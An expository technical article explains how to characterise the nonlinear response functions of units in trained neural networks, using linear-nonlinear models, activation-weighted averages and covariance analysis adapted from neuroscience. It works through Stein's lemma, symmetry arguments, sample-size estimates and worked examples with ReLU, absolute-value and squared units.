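# Characterising the nonlinear response functions of units in trained neural networks

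## What is a unit's response function?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle should stand for. Characterising a unit's response function means working out how one of those numbers depends on the input, that is, which patterns raise or lower it and along what sort of curve. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with single cells in the ear, the eye and the cortex since the 1960s, and many of the methods come from their work.

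A *unit* is any element of a network that outputs one number, its *activation*, for a given input. It may be an ordinary neuron, one channel of a convolutional network (a network that slides the same small set of weights across an image) read at one position, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that re-describes a layer's numbers as a longer list in which only a few are active at a time). Unlike the spike count of a nerve cell, an activation can be negative. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of networks that model the mouse visual cortex, examined the 108 outputs of each network's visual encoder. It needed signed versions of the standard measures of orientation and contrast tuning, because those measures assume firing rates of zero or more.

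A unit's *response function*, f(x), is the whole mapping from a chosen input space to the unit's activation. The input x can be the pixels of an image or the activations of some earlier layer, and the same unit has a different response function in each case.

### Why ReLU does not settle the matter

Every artificial neuron has an *activation function*, a fixed formula that it applies to the weighted sum of its immediate inputs. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 of them. The most important one here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Anyone with the network's code can look up which formula a neuron uses.

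But the formula only describes how the neuron depends on the layer directly below it, which for a first-layer neuron is the image. A neuron in the tenth layer depends on the pixels through ten such steps in sequence, each with its own weights, so its response as a function of the pixels need not look like ReLU.

Two layers are enough to show this. Let k·x be the sum of the pixels of x, each multiplied by its weight in k. Suppose two first-layer neurons have opposite weights, so that one outputs ReLU(k·x) and the other ReLU(−k·x). A second-layer neuron that adds them with weights +1 and +1 gets the absolute value |k·x|, and its own ReLU changes nothing because the sum is never negative. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is k·x and the neuron outputs ReLU(k·x). Both versions use ReLU and receive the same two inputs, but the first has the same activation for a pattern and its negative,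 while the second outputs zero for one of them.

Opposed pairs occur in trained networks. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) examined the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that each filter had a counterpart of almost opposite phase, light where the first is dark. This tendency was weaker in deeper layers. The paper's hypothesis is that the network learns such pairs because they preserve the negative half of the signal, which ReLU would otherwise erase. A later unit could approximate |k·x| by adding the outputs of a pair, but it might instead subtract them or combine them in a more complicated way, so its response has to be measured.

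### The linear-nonlinear model

The most direct way to measure a unit's response function is to divide the input space into cells and tabulate the unit's activation for one input from each, but this is practical only for a handful of input dimensions. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, point out that the data needed grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten brightness levels per pixel, a patch of 48 pixels has 10⁴⁸ cells.

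We need some assumption about f to make the problem manageable. One old approach is to approximate f by a polynomial in the pixels, called the Volterra series or, in a rearranged form, the Wiener series. For a 28 × 28 image, the second-order part has 307,720 coefficients and the third-order part has about 81 million, so in practice researchers keep only the low-order terms. Low-order polynomials fit poorly to functions that cut off or level out. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues observe in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (2006) that the nonlinearities of sensory neurons tend to need many terms.

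The *linear-nonlinear* (LN) model makes a different bet. It leaves the shape of the curve almost free and assumes instead that only a few directions in input space matter. In the simplest case there is one:

f(x) = g(k·x)

The vector k is the *filter*. The projection k·x, written as z from here on, is large and positive when the input resembles k, large and negative when it resembles −k, and zero when the two are orthogonal. The function g maps z to an activation and can have any shape, including jumps. Changing x in a direction orthogonal to k does not change the activation. The choice of k and g is not quite unique, because doubling k and stretching g horizontally by the same factor gives the same f, as does reversing k and mirroring g. For this reason, k is usually scaled to length one and its sign is chosen by convention.

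With several filters the model becomes

f(x) = g(k₁·x, k₂·x, …, kₘ·x)

A standard example from Schwartz and colleagues is an idealised complex cell, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, whose firing rate follows (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)². If the filters k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and of length one, rotating both by the same angle within their plane leaves the firing rate unchanged. Data can therefore determine the plane but not which pair of filters within it is the "real" one. The plane is the cell's *relevant subspace*. In general, a unit's relevant subspace is the smallest set of directions such that its activation depends only on the input's projections onto them.

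Statisticians study the same object under other names. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as f(x) = g(Lx), where the rows of the matrix L span the "index space" and g is the "link function". They also require a unique smallest subspace, which is guaranteed to exist if the inputs fill an open, convex region (one without dents or holes). The subspace is not unique if, for example, two pixels are equal in every image of a data set. A unit that reads the left pixel then produces the same outputs as one that reads the right pixel, so neither direction is uniquely relevant.

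A first-layer neuron fits the one-filter model exactly. A second-layer neuron that takes input from fifty first-layer neurons may depend on as many as fifty directions, and in deeper layers the number can grow to the full dimension of the input. An LN model with a few filters is therefore only an approximation for deep units, and its accuracy needs to be checked.

Fitting the model means first finding the directions and then finding the curve. *What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2008) similarly describes a neuron's computation as a reduction of dimensions followed by a nonlinearity. Once the filter is known, each input reduces to a single number, so a simple histogram of those numbers can replace the infeasible 48-dimensional table. According to *Comparison of objective functions for estimating linear-nonlinear models* (Sharpee, 2008), a researcher with Gaussian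 inputs can find the directions without knowing the form of the curve, but with other inputs a wrong assumption about the curve leads to systematic errors in the directions.

Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall also found that the standard techniques failed to recover the known computation of even a simple textbook model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its input and fires at a threshold. They addressed this by analysing only isolated spikes and accounting for the silences before them. A unit in a feedforward network keeps no trace of earlier inputs, so it does not have this problem, but a recurrent unit could.

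The second task also requires the *response curve*, which is the expected activation as a function of the projection onto one filter. It is g itself when there is only one filter, and otherwise it averages over the other filters. For the complex cell above, with perpendicular unit-length filters and inputs of variance one, the response curve along k₁ is z² + 1, where the 1 is the average contribution of k₂.

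### White noise, covariance and whitening

Most of the methods start from *Gaussian white noise*, random inputs in which each pixel independently takes a value from the same bell-shaped distribution. *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* (Ringach and Shapley, 2004) compares it to the "snow" on a television with no channel. As points in input space, these inputs form a round cloud that favours no direction, so any lopsidedness in the subset that activates a unit must come from the unit.

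Real images do not form a round cloud like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. *Covariance* measures this tendency. It is positive for two pixels that rise and fall together, negative for two that move in opposite directions, and zero for two with no linear relation. The covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of pixels, with each pixel's own variance on the diagonal. If the cloud is an ellipsoid, the matrix's *eigenvectors* point along its long and short axes. Each eigenvector has an *eigenvalue*, which is the variance of the inputs in that direction.

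Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Their covariance matrix has one eigenvector along which both pixels brighten together, with eigenvalue 1.8, and another along which one brightens as the other darkens, with eigenvalue 0.2. The cloud of pixel values is an ellipse three times as long as it is wide.

*Whitening* makes the ellipse round again. It subtracts the mean and divides the input along each eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the standard procedure for ellipsoidal clouds, which is to whiten the inputs, estimate the filter, and transform the result back to the original space. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) gives the equivalent correction, which multiplies the estimate by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Both methods can amplify estimation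 error. In the two-pixel example, whitening stretches the thin direction by a factor of about 2.2, and any estimation error in that direction grows with it. Whitened photographs are still not Gaussian noise, because whitening removes only the correlations between pairs of pixels and leaves all other structure, such as edges, in place.

### Even and odd parts

The two second-layer neurons from earlier differed in how they treated a pattern and its negative. A small piece of algebra makes the difference exact. Any response function splits into an *even part* and an *odd part*:

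even part = ½ [f(x) + f(−x)]

odd part = ½ [f(x) − f(−x)]

A unit's response function f(x) is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when x changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with x. A response is *symmetric* if the odd part is zero for every input, and *asymmetric* otherwise.

Three example units recur from here on, each with a single filter and z = k·x.

| Unit | Activation at z = 2 | Activation at z = −2 | Even part | Odd part |
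|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 2 | 0 | ½\|z\| | ½z |
| \|z\| | 2 | 2 | \|z\| | 0 |
| z² | 4 | 4 | z² | 0 |

ReLU(z) is the average of z and |z|, so it is asymmetric even though one of its two components is even. The units |z| and z² are both even and differ only in the shape of their curves, since |z| has straight arms that meet in a kink at zero, while z² is smooth and gets steeper away from zero. Separate tests for symmetry can therefore distinguish ReLU(z) from |z|, but distinguishing |z| from z² depends entirely on the shape of the curve. Schwartz and colleagues simulate close relatives of ReLU(z) and z². Their model simple cell sets negative projections to zero and squares the positive ones, and their model complex cell sums two squares.

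The "negative" of an input is defined only relative to a centre. For images the centre is usually uniform grey, so the negative of an image is its photographic negative. A unit that is symmetric about grey can be asymmetric about another centre. For example, the unit z² is symmetric about z = 0, but at a distance t from z = 1 it takes the value (1 + t)², which has an odd part of 2t. Experimenters have used this effect. xcorr's *Reverse correlation* (2020), a blog post on these methods, describes how Movshon and colleagues mapped complex cells in 1978 by keeping one line on the screen as an anchor and measuring the effect of a second line.

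### What a researcher can get at

The methods a researcher can use depend on their access to the unit. The least demanding kind of access is a record of activations on inputs that someone else chose, such as a set of photographs or a body of text. It is better if the researcher can choose the inputs, because they can then use white noise, or an image and its exact negative. The third kind is access to the inside of the system, either to the weights or to the gradient, which lists how much the activation would change for a tiny change in each component of the input.

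An experimenter can record a biological neuron while showing the animal noise on a screen, but recording time is limited, and the same stimulus may elicit a different number of spikes the next time. Gradients are unavailable, and usually so are the weights. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, explain that researchers with access to an artificial network can record all its units at once for arbitrary stimuli, read the complete weight matrix, perform precise ablations, usually compute gradients, and even know the full history of what the network saw in training. They can also collect far more data. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran a million small noise images through a trained classifier in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

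Estimating a response function is useful even when the weights are known and the network already computes the function exactly, because a filter and a curve make a description short enough to read. Barrett and colleagues note that full access has not made networks easy to understand, and that AlexNet alone has 60 million parameters. The kinds of access overlap more than the list suggests. The average of Gaussian noise inputs, weighted by the response, estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the response function, as xcorr shows, so an experimenter who can choose inputs freely can approximate the gradient without knowing the weights. Methods that use exact gradients and weights can reveal more.

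### Where the methods come from

The techniques began in hearing research. In *Triggered Correlation*, De Boer and Kuyper (1968) showed that a laboratory machine built to average responses could also compute the correlation between two signals. Ringach and Shapley credit them with bringing "reverse correlation" into neuroscience. The method is called "reverse" because it starts from each spike and looks back at the stimulus that came before it. It rests on a theorem that Bussgang published in 1952: with Gaussian noise as input, a nonlinear stage after a linear filter changes the size of the measured correlation but not its shape. Sutter applied the method to the visual cortex of cats in 1975, and de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek added the covariance method in 1988. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues called receptive-field analysis a canonical method for artificial networks too, although their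 main example was synthesising images that drive a unit as hard as possible. Borji and Lin returned to noise, using spike-triggered averaging to derive the filters of trained convolutional networks.

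## What does an activation-weighted average of inputs recover?

The simplest way to estimate a unit's filter is to feed the unit random inputs and average them, giving more weight to inputs that activate it more. Anything in the inputs that doesn't affect the activation cancels out, and what remains should resemble the filter. Neuroscientists do this with spikes and call the result the *spike-triggered average* (STA). The equivalent for a network unit is the *activation-weighted average*. It works for only some units. Of the three example units from the previous section, it recovers the filter of ReLU(z) but recovers nothing for |z| or z².

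### The procedure

1. Generate N inputs x₁, …, x_N of Gaussian white noise, with mean zero and variance one in each of the d pixels. Zero stands for uniform grey.
2. Run each input through the network and record the unit's activation yᵢ.
3. Compute the mean activation ȳ and subtract it from every yᵢ.
4. Multiply each input by its centred activation and average the products:

   a = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) xᵢ

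5. If the inputs are correlated, with covariance matrix C, multiply a by C⁻¹.
6. Scale the result to length one.

Inputs that leave the unit below its mean activation get negative weights, so they enter the average as their photographic negatives.

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, applied the version for spikes to macaque ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. The stimulus was a flickering coloured checkerboard, so the average was a short film. For one cell, it showed a spot brightening shortly before the spike, with a weak dark ring around it. Squares far from the spot stayed grey, as did every frame more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike, because the stimulus affected the cell's firing for only about that long.

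### Why not divide by the summed activation?

The usual formula for spikes is Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ, the sum of the inputs that preceded spikes divided by the number of spikes. Chichilnisky's derivation assumes that the mean spike count settles at a nonzero value. Borji and Lin kept the division in their definition when they applied the method to neural networks. Dividing by Σ yᵢ causes no problem for a ReLU, whose output is never negative, as long as the unit is active for some of the inputs.

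If activations can be negative, the denominator of the weighted average, which is the mean activation, can be negative or close to zero. Under white noise ReLU(z) has a mean of about 0.40, so a unit that computes ReLU(z) − 1 has a mean of −0.60, and dividing by it reverses the filter's sign. A unit that computes ReLU(z) − 0.4 has a mean of −0.001, which is smaller in magnitude than the random error of about 0.006 in a mean over 10,000 inputs. The sign of the recovered filter is then close to random, and its length is uninformative.

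Skipping the division but leaving the mean in place is safer, though it can make the result much less accurate. For the unit ReLU(z) + 10, the constant adds ten times the average noise image to the result. With 784 pixels and 10,000 inputs, this extra term has a length of about 2.8, while the part along the filter has a length of 0.5. Step 3 removes the constant exactly.

### Stein's lemma

For Gaussian inputs, a single integration by parts explains why the average is related to the filter. Take one dimension first. The bell curve p(z), with mean zero and variance one, has the derivative p′(z) = −z p(z). Therefore

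E[z g(z)] = ∫ g(z) z p(z) dz = −∫ g(z) p′(z) dz = ∫ g′(z) p(z) dz = E[g′(z)]

The boundary terms vanish as long as g grows more slowly than the bell curve decays, as any polynomial does. Statisticians call this identity *Stein's lemma* after Charles Stein, who used it in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1981) to work out the expected error of a family of estimators.

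The same steps work in d dimensions. A Gaussian density p(x) with mean zero and covariance C satisfies x p(x) = −C ∇p(x). Multiplying both sides by f(x) and integrating by parts gives

E[x f(x)] = C E[∇f(x)]

As N grows, the average from step 4 converges to the left-hand side. Subtracting ȳ makes no difference in this limit because the inputs have mean zero. With white noise, C is the identity matrix, so the average converges to the gradient averaged over the noise. Nothing so far assumes a linear-nonlinear model.

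If the unit does have a single filter, f(x) = g(k·x), then its gradient is g′(z)k at every input. Only the length and sign of the gradient vary, so

E[x f(x)] = E[g′(z)] C k

Multiplying the raw average by C⁻¹ gives the filter scaled by the average slope of the curve g. In the earlier two-pixel example, the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. For a ReLU unit that reads only the left pixel, the raw average is (0.5, 0.4). The second entry is nonzero, even though the unit ignores the right pixel, because that pixel tends to be bright whenever the left one is. Multiplying by C⁻¹ removes this effect and gives (0.5, 0).

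The alternative is to whiten the inputs first and convert the filter back afterwards. If M is the whitening matrix, Chichilnisky points out that the filter must be multiplied by the transpose of M, since a filter w applied to Mx gives the same number as Mᵀw applied to x. Using M⁻¹ instead is an easy mistake, because M⁻¹ converts a whitened input back to the original.

With several filters, every gradient lies in the relevant subspace, and so does their average. But the average is only one direction, which need not match any of the filters. For example, a unit that adds ReLU(k₁·x) and ReLU(k₂·x) has the average ½(k₁ + k₂). Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with four filters of different orientations, whose outputs it rectified, squared and summed. The average was a round spot with a surround and had no orientation. Someone who saw only this average could easily conclude that the neuron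 is insensitive to orientation.

### The argument from symmetry

Stein's lemma requires g to have a slope almost everywhere and no jumps. ReLU qualifies, because its kink is a single point, but a unit that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 does not. Chichilnisky gives an argument that needs neither derivatives nor normally distributed inputs. It requires only *spherical symmetry*, meaning that any two inputs of the same length are equally likely.

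Draw a line through the origin along the filter k, scaled to length one. Each input x has a mirror image on the other side of this line, x* = 2(k·x)k − x. If k = (1, 0), for example, the mirror image of (1, 3) is (1, −3). The two inputs have the same length, so they are equally likely. They also have the same projection onto k, so the unit gives them the same activation and they enter the average with the same weight. Their sum is 2(k·x)k, which lies on the line. Every input belongs to such a pair, so the whole average lies on the line too:

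E[x f(x)] = E[z g(z)] k

For Gaussian inputs and a g without jumps, the factor E[z g(z)] equals E[g′(z)] by Stein's lemma. For the switching unit, which outputs 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the factor is still E[z g(z)], which equals 0.40.

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, proved that for any input distribution without this symmetry, there is some response function for which the average converges to a wrong direction, however much data the experimenter collects. This result matters for photographs, which are far from symmetric in this sense.

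Some units are unaffected. Many experimenters use binary noise, in which each pixel is either black or white, and Chichilnisky notes that the average is still proportional to the filter for neurons that are exactly linear or half-wave rectified (the neuroscientist's term for ReLU). For ReLU, this is because the even part of ReLU(z), ½|z|, cancels out of the average, and the odd part, ½z, is linear. If the threshold is not zero, the odd part is not linear and this argument fails.

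### The link to regression

Suppose that a researcher ignores the nonlinearity altogether and fits a straight-line model, y ≈ b + w·x, by least squares. The weights that minimise the squared error are

w = Ĉ⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)

where x̄ is the mean input and Ĉ is the covariance matrix of the sample. Apart from centring the inputs as well, this is the activation-weighted average after step 5. Borji and Lin likewise state that the whitened average is equivalent to least-squares regression.

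For a ReLU unit, the linear model gets only the response curve wrong. Its best fit under Gaussian noise is 0.40 + 0.5z, which is negative for many inputs even though the unit's output never is. The weight vector w still points along k, so any standard regression program can estimate the filter of a nonlinear unit if the inputs are Gaussian.

### The factor for the three example units

All of this requires the average slope E[g′(z)] to be nonzero. ReLU(z) has slope 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, and white noise makes the two signs equally likely, so the average slope is ½. The slope of |z| is 1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, and the slope of z² is 2z, so both average to 0.

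Both zeros come from the same cancellation that removes half of ReLU. If a unit responds equally to x and −x, the two inputs have equal weights and opposite signs, so they cancel in the average. Only the odd part of the unit's response therefore contributes.

### How many inputs does it take?

With finite data, the average also contains some leftover noise. Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, calculated its size exactly for Gaussian inputs and a real-valued output that depends on a single projection. For white noise, a unit-length k and the plain average (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, the expected squared error is

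(1/N) [σ² + η²(d − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of yz and η² is the mean of y². The first term is error along the filter, which only makes the estimate longer or shorter. The second is spread over the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the filter, and this is the part that tilts the estimate. Writing μ for E[yz], the length of the part along the filter, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true filter is about

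μ / √(μ² + η²(d − 1)/N)

For a ReLU unit, μ = 0.5 and η² = 0.5. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d = 784, so the cosine is about 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.5 × 784/N). This is 0.62 for 1,000 inputs, an angle of roughly 51 degrees, and 0.93 for 10,000. At N = 1,000, the error in any one direction is only 0.02, but the errors in 783 directions add up to a vector of length 0.63, longer than the signal, which has length 0.5.

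Subtracting the mean activation also reduces the error here, because it replaces η² with the variance of y, which is 0.34 for a ReLU unit. When there is plenty of data, regression reduces the error further, because the only part of the activation that still causes error is the part the straight line doesn't explain, which has a variance of 0.09. But regression also has to estimate the covariance matrix, so the term 0.5 × 784/N in the formula becomes about 0.09 × 784/(N − 784).

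| Inputs | Plain average | Mean subtracted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

So regression is the better choice with about 1,100 or more inputs, and it has no unique solution with fewer than 785. These figures are for a noise-free unit with exactly one filter. Borji and Lin sorted noise images by predicted class instead of weighting them by activation, and their averages for handwritten digits began to look like the digits at around 10,000 images.

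Other units need more data. Paninski found that, for spikes, the angular error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes, and is inversely proportional to how far the average spike-triggering input lies from zero along the filter. Plan and colleagues' formula gives the same result for small angles when the unit outputs only 0 or 1. ReLU(z − 2) is active for only 2.3% of white-noise inputs and needs about eight times as many inputs as ReLU(z) to reach the same accuracy. The nearly symmetric unit |z − 0.1| needs about 42 times as many as ReLU(z).

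Prior knowledge of the filter can reduce the number of inputs needed. If only s of the d pixels have nonzero weights, a researcher can set all but the s largest entries of the average to zero. Plan and colleagues show that the number of inputs then needs to grow only in proportion to s log(2d/s), rather than d. A unit early in a convolutional network is a good candidate for this method because it receives input from only a small patch of the image.

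### When the average is zero

*Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, a 2026 paper on early models of the nervous system, simulates both outcomes with 120,000 samples. The correlation between the average and the true filter was 0.990 for a unit with one filter and an asymmetric curve, and 0.061 for a unit that responded to the square of the projection. The second unit was just as selective as the first, and the paper notes that a failure of the method can be mistaken for a lack of selectivity.

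The computed average is never exactly zero, so the failure is easy to miss. For the unit z² with 784 pixels and 10,000 inputs, the average has a length of about 0.40, not far from the 0.5 that a ReLU unit would give, but it consists entirely of sampling noise. Its cosine with the true filter is typically below 0.1. Collecting a hundred times more data would make the vector ten times shorter without improving its direction.

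Step 6 then scales this noise to length one, and the error carries over into the second half of the analysis. Simoncelli and colleagues note that a zero average gives no information about the linear stage of the model, and without a filter there is nothing to plot the activation against. A researcher who uses the noise vector anyway gets an almost flat line, as if the unit did not respond to its input. If the vector's cosine with k is 0.08, the expected activation on fresh inputs is 1.00 at one standard deviation along the estimated filter and 1.05 at three. Along the true filter, it would rise from 1 to 9 over the same range.

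Schwartz and colleagues describe a test for this. They shift the recorded spikes by a random amount of time relative to the stimulus, recompute the average, and repeat this 1,000 times to find the lengths that the average can have by chance. For a feedforward unit, shuffling the activations among the inputs is enough. For a ReLU unit with 784 pixels and only 1,000 inputs, the shuffled averages would have a length of about 0.52, give or take 0.01, and the real one about 0.72. The test can therefore detect a filter with far fewer inputs than a good estimate of it requires.

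A unit can fail the test without being symmetric. The curve z³ − 3z is odd, but its slope, 3z² − 3, is negative in the middle and positive further out. Under white noise of variance one, the negative and positive slopes cancel exactly. They would not cancel under noise of a different variance.

Moving the centre of the noise makes it possible to recover a symmetric unit's filter, which changing the variance does not. Stein's lemma holds around any point, so if the inputs are a fixed image x₀ plus white noise, averaging only the noise, weighted by the activation, gives the mean gradient around x₀. For z² this is 2(k·x₀)k, so the average recovers the filter unless x₀ is orthogonal to it. At k·x₀ = 1, the estimate is almost as accurate as for a ReLU unit with the same number of inputs. The researcher must be able to choose the inputs, however, and each centre yields only one direction. For the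 complex cell with two filters, the result is 2(k₁·x₀)k₁ + 2(k₂·x₀)k₂, a mixture of the filters that depends on x₀, so a single centre cannot reveal the plane they span.

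## What does the activation-weighted covariance add?

The average fails for |z| and z² because an input and its negative cancel. The products of pairs of pixel values don't cancel, because they stay the same when every pixel changes sign. If a unit responds strongly to both large positive and large negative projections onto k, the inputs that activate it are more spread out along k than the noise as a whole. The *activation-weighted covariance* measures this spread in every direction, using the same recordings as the average. Neuroscientists call the version for spikes *spike-triggered covariance* (STC).

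In *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the average missed the squared unit's filter (correlation 0.061), but the leading direction of the activation-weighted covariance recovered it (correlation 0.989).

### From spread to curvature

The computation takes the formula for the average and replaces each input xᵢ with the matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ, which lists the product of every pair of pixels:

M = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

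For any direction u of length one, uᵀMu is the mean of (u·x)², weighted by the centred activation. It is positive if inputs far from zero along u tend to activate the unit more than inputs near zero do. As with the average, we do not divide by the summed activation.

Under white noise, M converges to E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)], where the identity matrix I is the covariance of the noise. Stein's lemma turned the average into a mean gradient, and a second integration by parts does something similar here. In one dimension, the second derivative of the bell curve is p″(z) = (z² − 1) p(z). Therefore, for a smooth curve g,

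E[g(z)(z² − 1)] = ∫ g(z) p″(z) dz = ∫ g″(z) p(z) dz = E[g″(z)]

Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2005), in *Features and dimensions*, derive the version for many dimensions by applying the first-order identity twice. For white noise it becomes

E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = E[∇²f(x)]

The *Hessian* ∇²f is the matrix of all second derivatives of f. The average therefore estimates the mean slope of the response function, and M estimates its mean curvature. A researcher with access to gradients can compute Hessians directly, but estimating M requires only inputs and activations. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance C, the left-hand side has C in place of I and the right-hand side becomes C E[∇²f(x)] C, so multiplying by C⁻¹ on the left and right removes the effect of the correlations.

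For a unit with one filter, f(x) = g(k·x), the Hessian is g″(z)kkᵀ, and so

E[∇²f(x)] = E[g″(z)] kkᵀ

This matrix has k as an eigenvector with eigenvalue E[g″(z)], and every direction perpendicular to k has eigenvalue zero. A unit with m filters gives at most m nonzero eigenvalues, because its Hessian contains only products of those filters. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck point out that counting the nonzero eigenvalues tests whether a neuron depends on only a few directions, without assuming anything about the shape of the nonlinearity.

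ReLU(z) and |z| have no second derivative at their kinks, but integrating by parts only once gives an expression for the coefficient along k that doesn't need one. The coefficient is also equal to E[z g′(z)]. For ReLU this is the mean of z with negative values counted as zero, which is 0.40. For |z| it is the mean of |z|, which is 0.80, and for z² it is the mean of 2z², which is 2.

ReLU's coefficient is half that of |z| because only the even part of a response contributes to M, and the even part of ReLU(z) is ½|z|. The average depends only on the odd part. Both fail to detect some curves, such as z³ − 3z from the previous section, which has an average slope of zero and, because it is odd, an M that converges to zero. Schwartz and colleagues consider such cases possible in theory but say that most known nonlinearities of nerve cells change the mean of the spike-triggered inputs, their variance,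 or both.

### A proof with mirror images

The calculus above needs Gaussian inputs. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give a geometric proof that needs only spherical symmetry.

Let v be a direction of length one that is perpendicular to all of the unit's filters. Reflect each input x in the plane perpendicular to v, which gives x* = x − 2(v·x)v. As in Chichilnisky's argument, the two inputs are equally likely and get the same weight. Multiplying their two matrices by v and adding the results gives

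xxᵀv + x*x*ᵀv = (v·x)(x − x*) = 2(v·x)² v

Everything except v cancels, so v is an eigenvector. The same holds for every irrelevant direction, and they all share one eigenvalue. If two of them had different eigenvalues, their sum would not be an eigenvector, even though it is also an irrelevant direction. A relevant direction can therefore show up as an eigenvalue that differs from the shared one.

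With Gaussian white noise, the baseline is known in advance to be 0 for M, or 1 if the researcher computes the variance of the weighted inputs instead. For other spherical distributions, it depends on the unit. Samengo and Gollisch simulated a neuron with two filters and 20-dimensional inputs that all had the same length. The baseline variance fell to 0.8, because an input with a large projection onto the filters had smaller components in other directions. A researcher who gives all noise images the same contrast should therefore compare the eigenvalues with one another rather than with 1.

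Binary noise isn't spherically symmetric, and it can produce false filters. When Schwartz and colleagues used it on a simulated neuron with two suppressive filters, they found four suppressive eigenvalues, all statistically significant.

### Excitatory and suppressive directions

The sign of an eigenvalue of M indicates how the activation changes, on average, as the projection moves away from zero in either direction. Neuroscientists call the direction *excitatory* if the activation rises, which increases the variance of the weighted inputs, and *suppressive* if it falls, which reduces the variance.

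In the complex cell from the first section, with activation (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)², both filters are excitatory. Neuroscientists call this the *energy model*. If the filters are perpendicular and have unit length, M has eigenvalue 2 along each filter and 0 in every direction perpendicular to both. Schwartz and colleagues simulated such a cell with 50,000 noise stimuli of 48 dimensions, which produced 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average had no visible structure, but two eigenvalues were much larger than the others, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two filters.

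Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck encountered the same situation in the fly neuron H1. H1 responds to motion in the same way when contrast is reversed, so the average stimulus before a spike showed nothing statistically significant. They then examined the covariance, whose change before a spike was a very smooth matrix, consistent with a few relevant directions.

Suppression is harder to picture, because a suppressive filter never activates the unit by itself. Schwartz, Chichilnisky and Simoncelli (2002), in *Characterizing neural gain control using spike-triggered covariance*, studied *gain control*, in which a neuron's response to one filter is divided by its response to others. In their model, the probability of a spike is

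⌊k₀·x⌋² / (σ² + Σ wₙ (kₙ·x)²)

where ⌊ ⌋ sets negative values to zero, k₀ is the excitatory filter and the kₙ are suppressive filters with weights wₙ. Consider only inputs with the same projection onto k₀. The numerator is the same for all of them, but an input with a large projection onto k₁, positive or negative, has a larger denominator and is less likely to cause a spike. The inputs that do cause spikes therefore lie closer to zero along k₁ than the noise does.

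The simulated neuron had five suppressive filters and 324-dimensional inputs. From 600,000 inputs and about 37,000 spikes, the researchers found five eigenvalues clearly below the rest, whose eigenvectors approximately spanned the right subspace. In a salamander retinal ganglion cell that had fired only 623 spikes, they still found four significantly low eigenvalues.

Gain control also explained why the same cell's spike-triggered average had a slower time course at low contrast than at high contrast, as if the filter had changed. A suppressive filter that isn't perpendicular to k₀ tilts the average away from k₀, and more so for strong stimuli, because σ² dominates the denominator for weak ones. A fitted model with one fixed excitatory filter reproduced the change. Many artificial networks contain layers that divide activations by a measure of their overall size, so units after such layers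 can have suppressive directions too.

### When an excitatory filter looks suppressive

Neuroscientists usually compute a true covariance. Unlike M, it divides by the summed activation and measures the spread around the activation-weighted average rather than around zero. Measuring around the average can make an excitatory filter look suppressive. The table gives the values along k for the three example units, with a baseline of 0 in the first column and 1 in the other two.

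| Unit | Coefficient in M | Weighted second moment | After subtracting the squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.40 | 2 | 0.43 |
| \|z\| | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| z² | 2 | 3 | 3 |

For ReLU, the second moment E[yz²]/E[y] is 2, twice the baseline. The weighted average of z is 0.5/0.40, or about 1.25. Subtracting its square, 1.57, leaves a variance of 0.43. The inputs that activate a ReLU unit all lie above zero, and they vary less around their own mean than the full noise does around zero. Someone who interprets low variance as suppression would wrongly conclude that the unit's only filter inhibits it.

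Samengo and Gollisch simulated a neuron with an asymmetric response along one filter and a symmetric response along another. When they subtracted the average, the first filter had the smallest eigenvalue. When they left the average in, both filters had eigenvalues above the baseline. The eigenvectors were the same in both cases, so the choice affected only how the filters were labelled.

Subtracting the activation-weighted average can also hide a filter from the covariance completely. For a unit with an exponential response, weighting white noise by eᶻ shifts the bell curve by one standard deviation without changing its width. The variance along the filter therefore stays at exactly 1, as in the unweighted noise, though the filter still shows up in the average.

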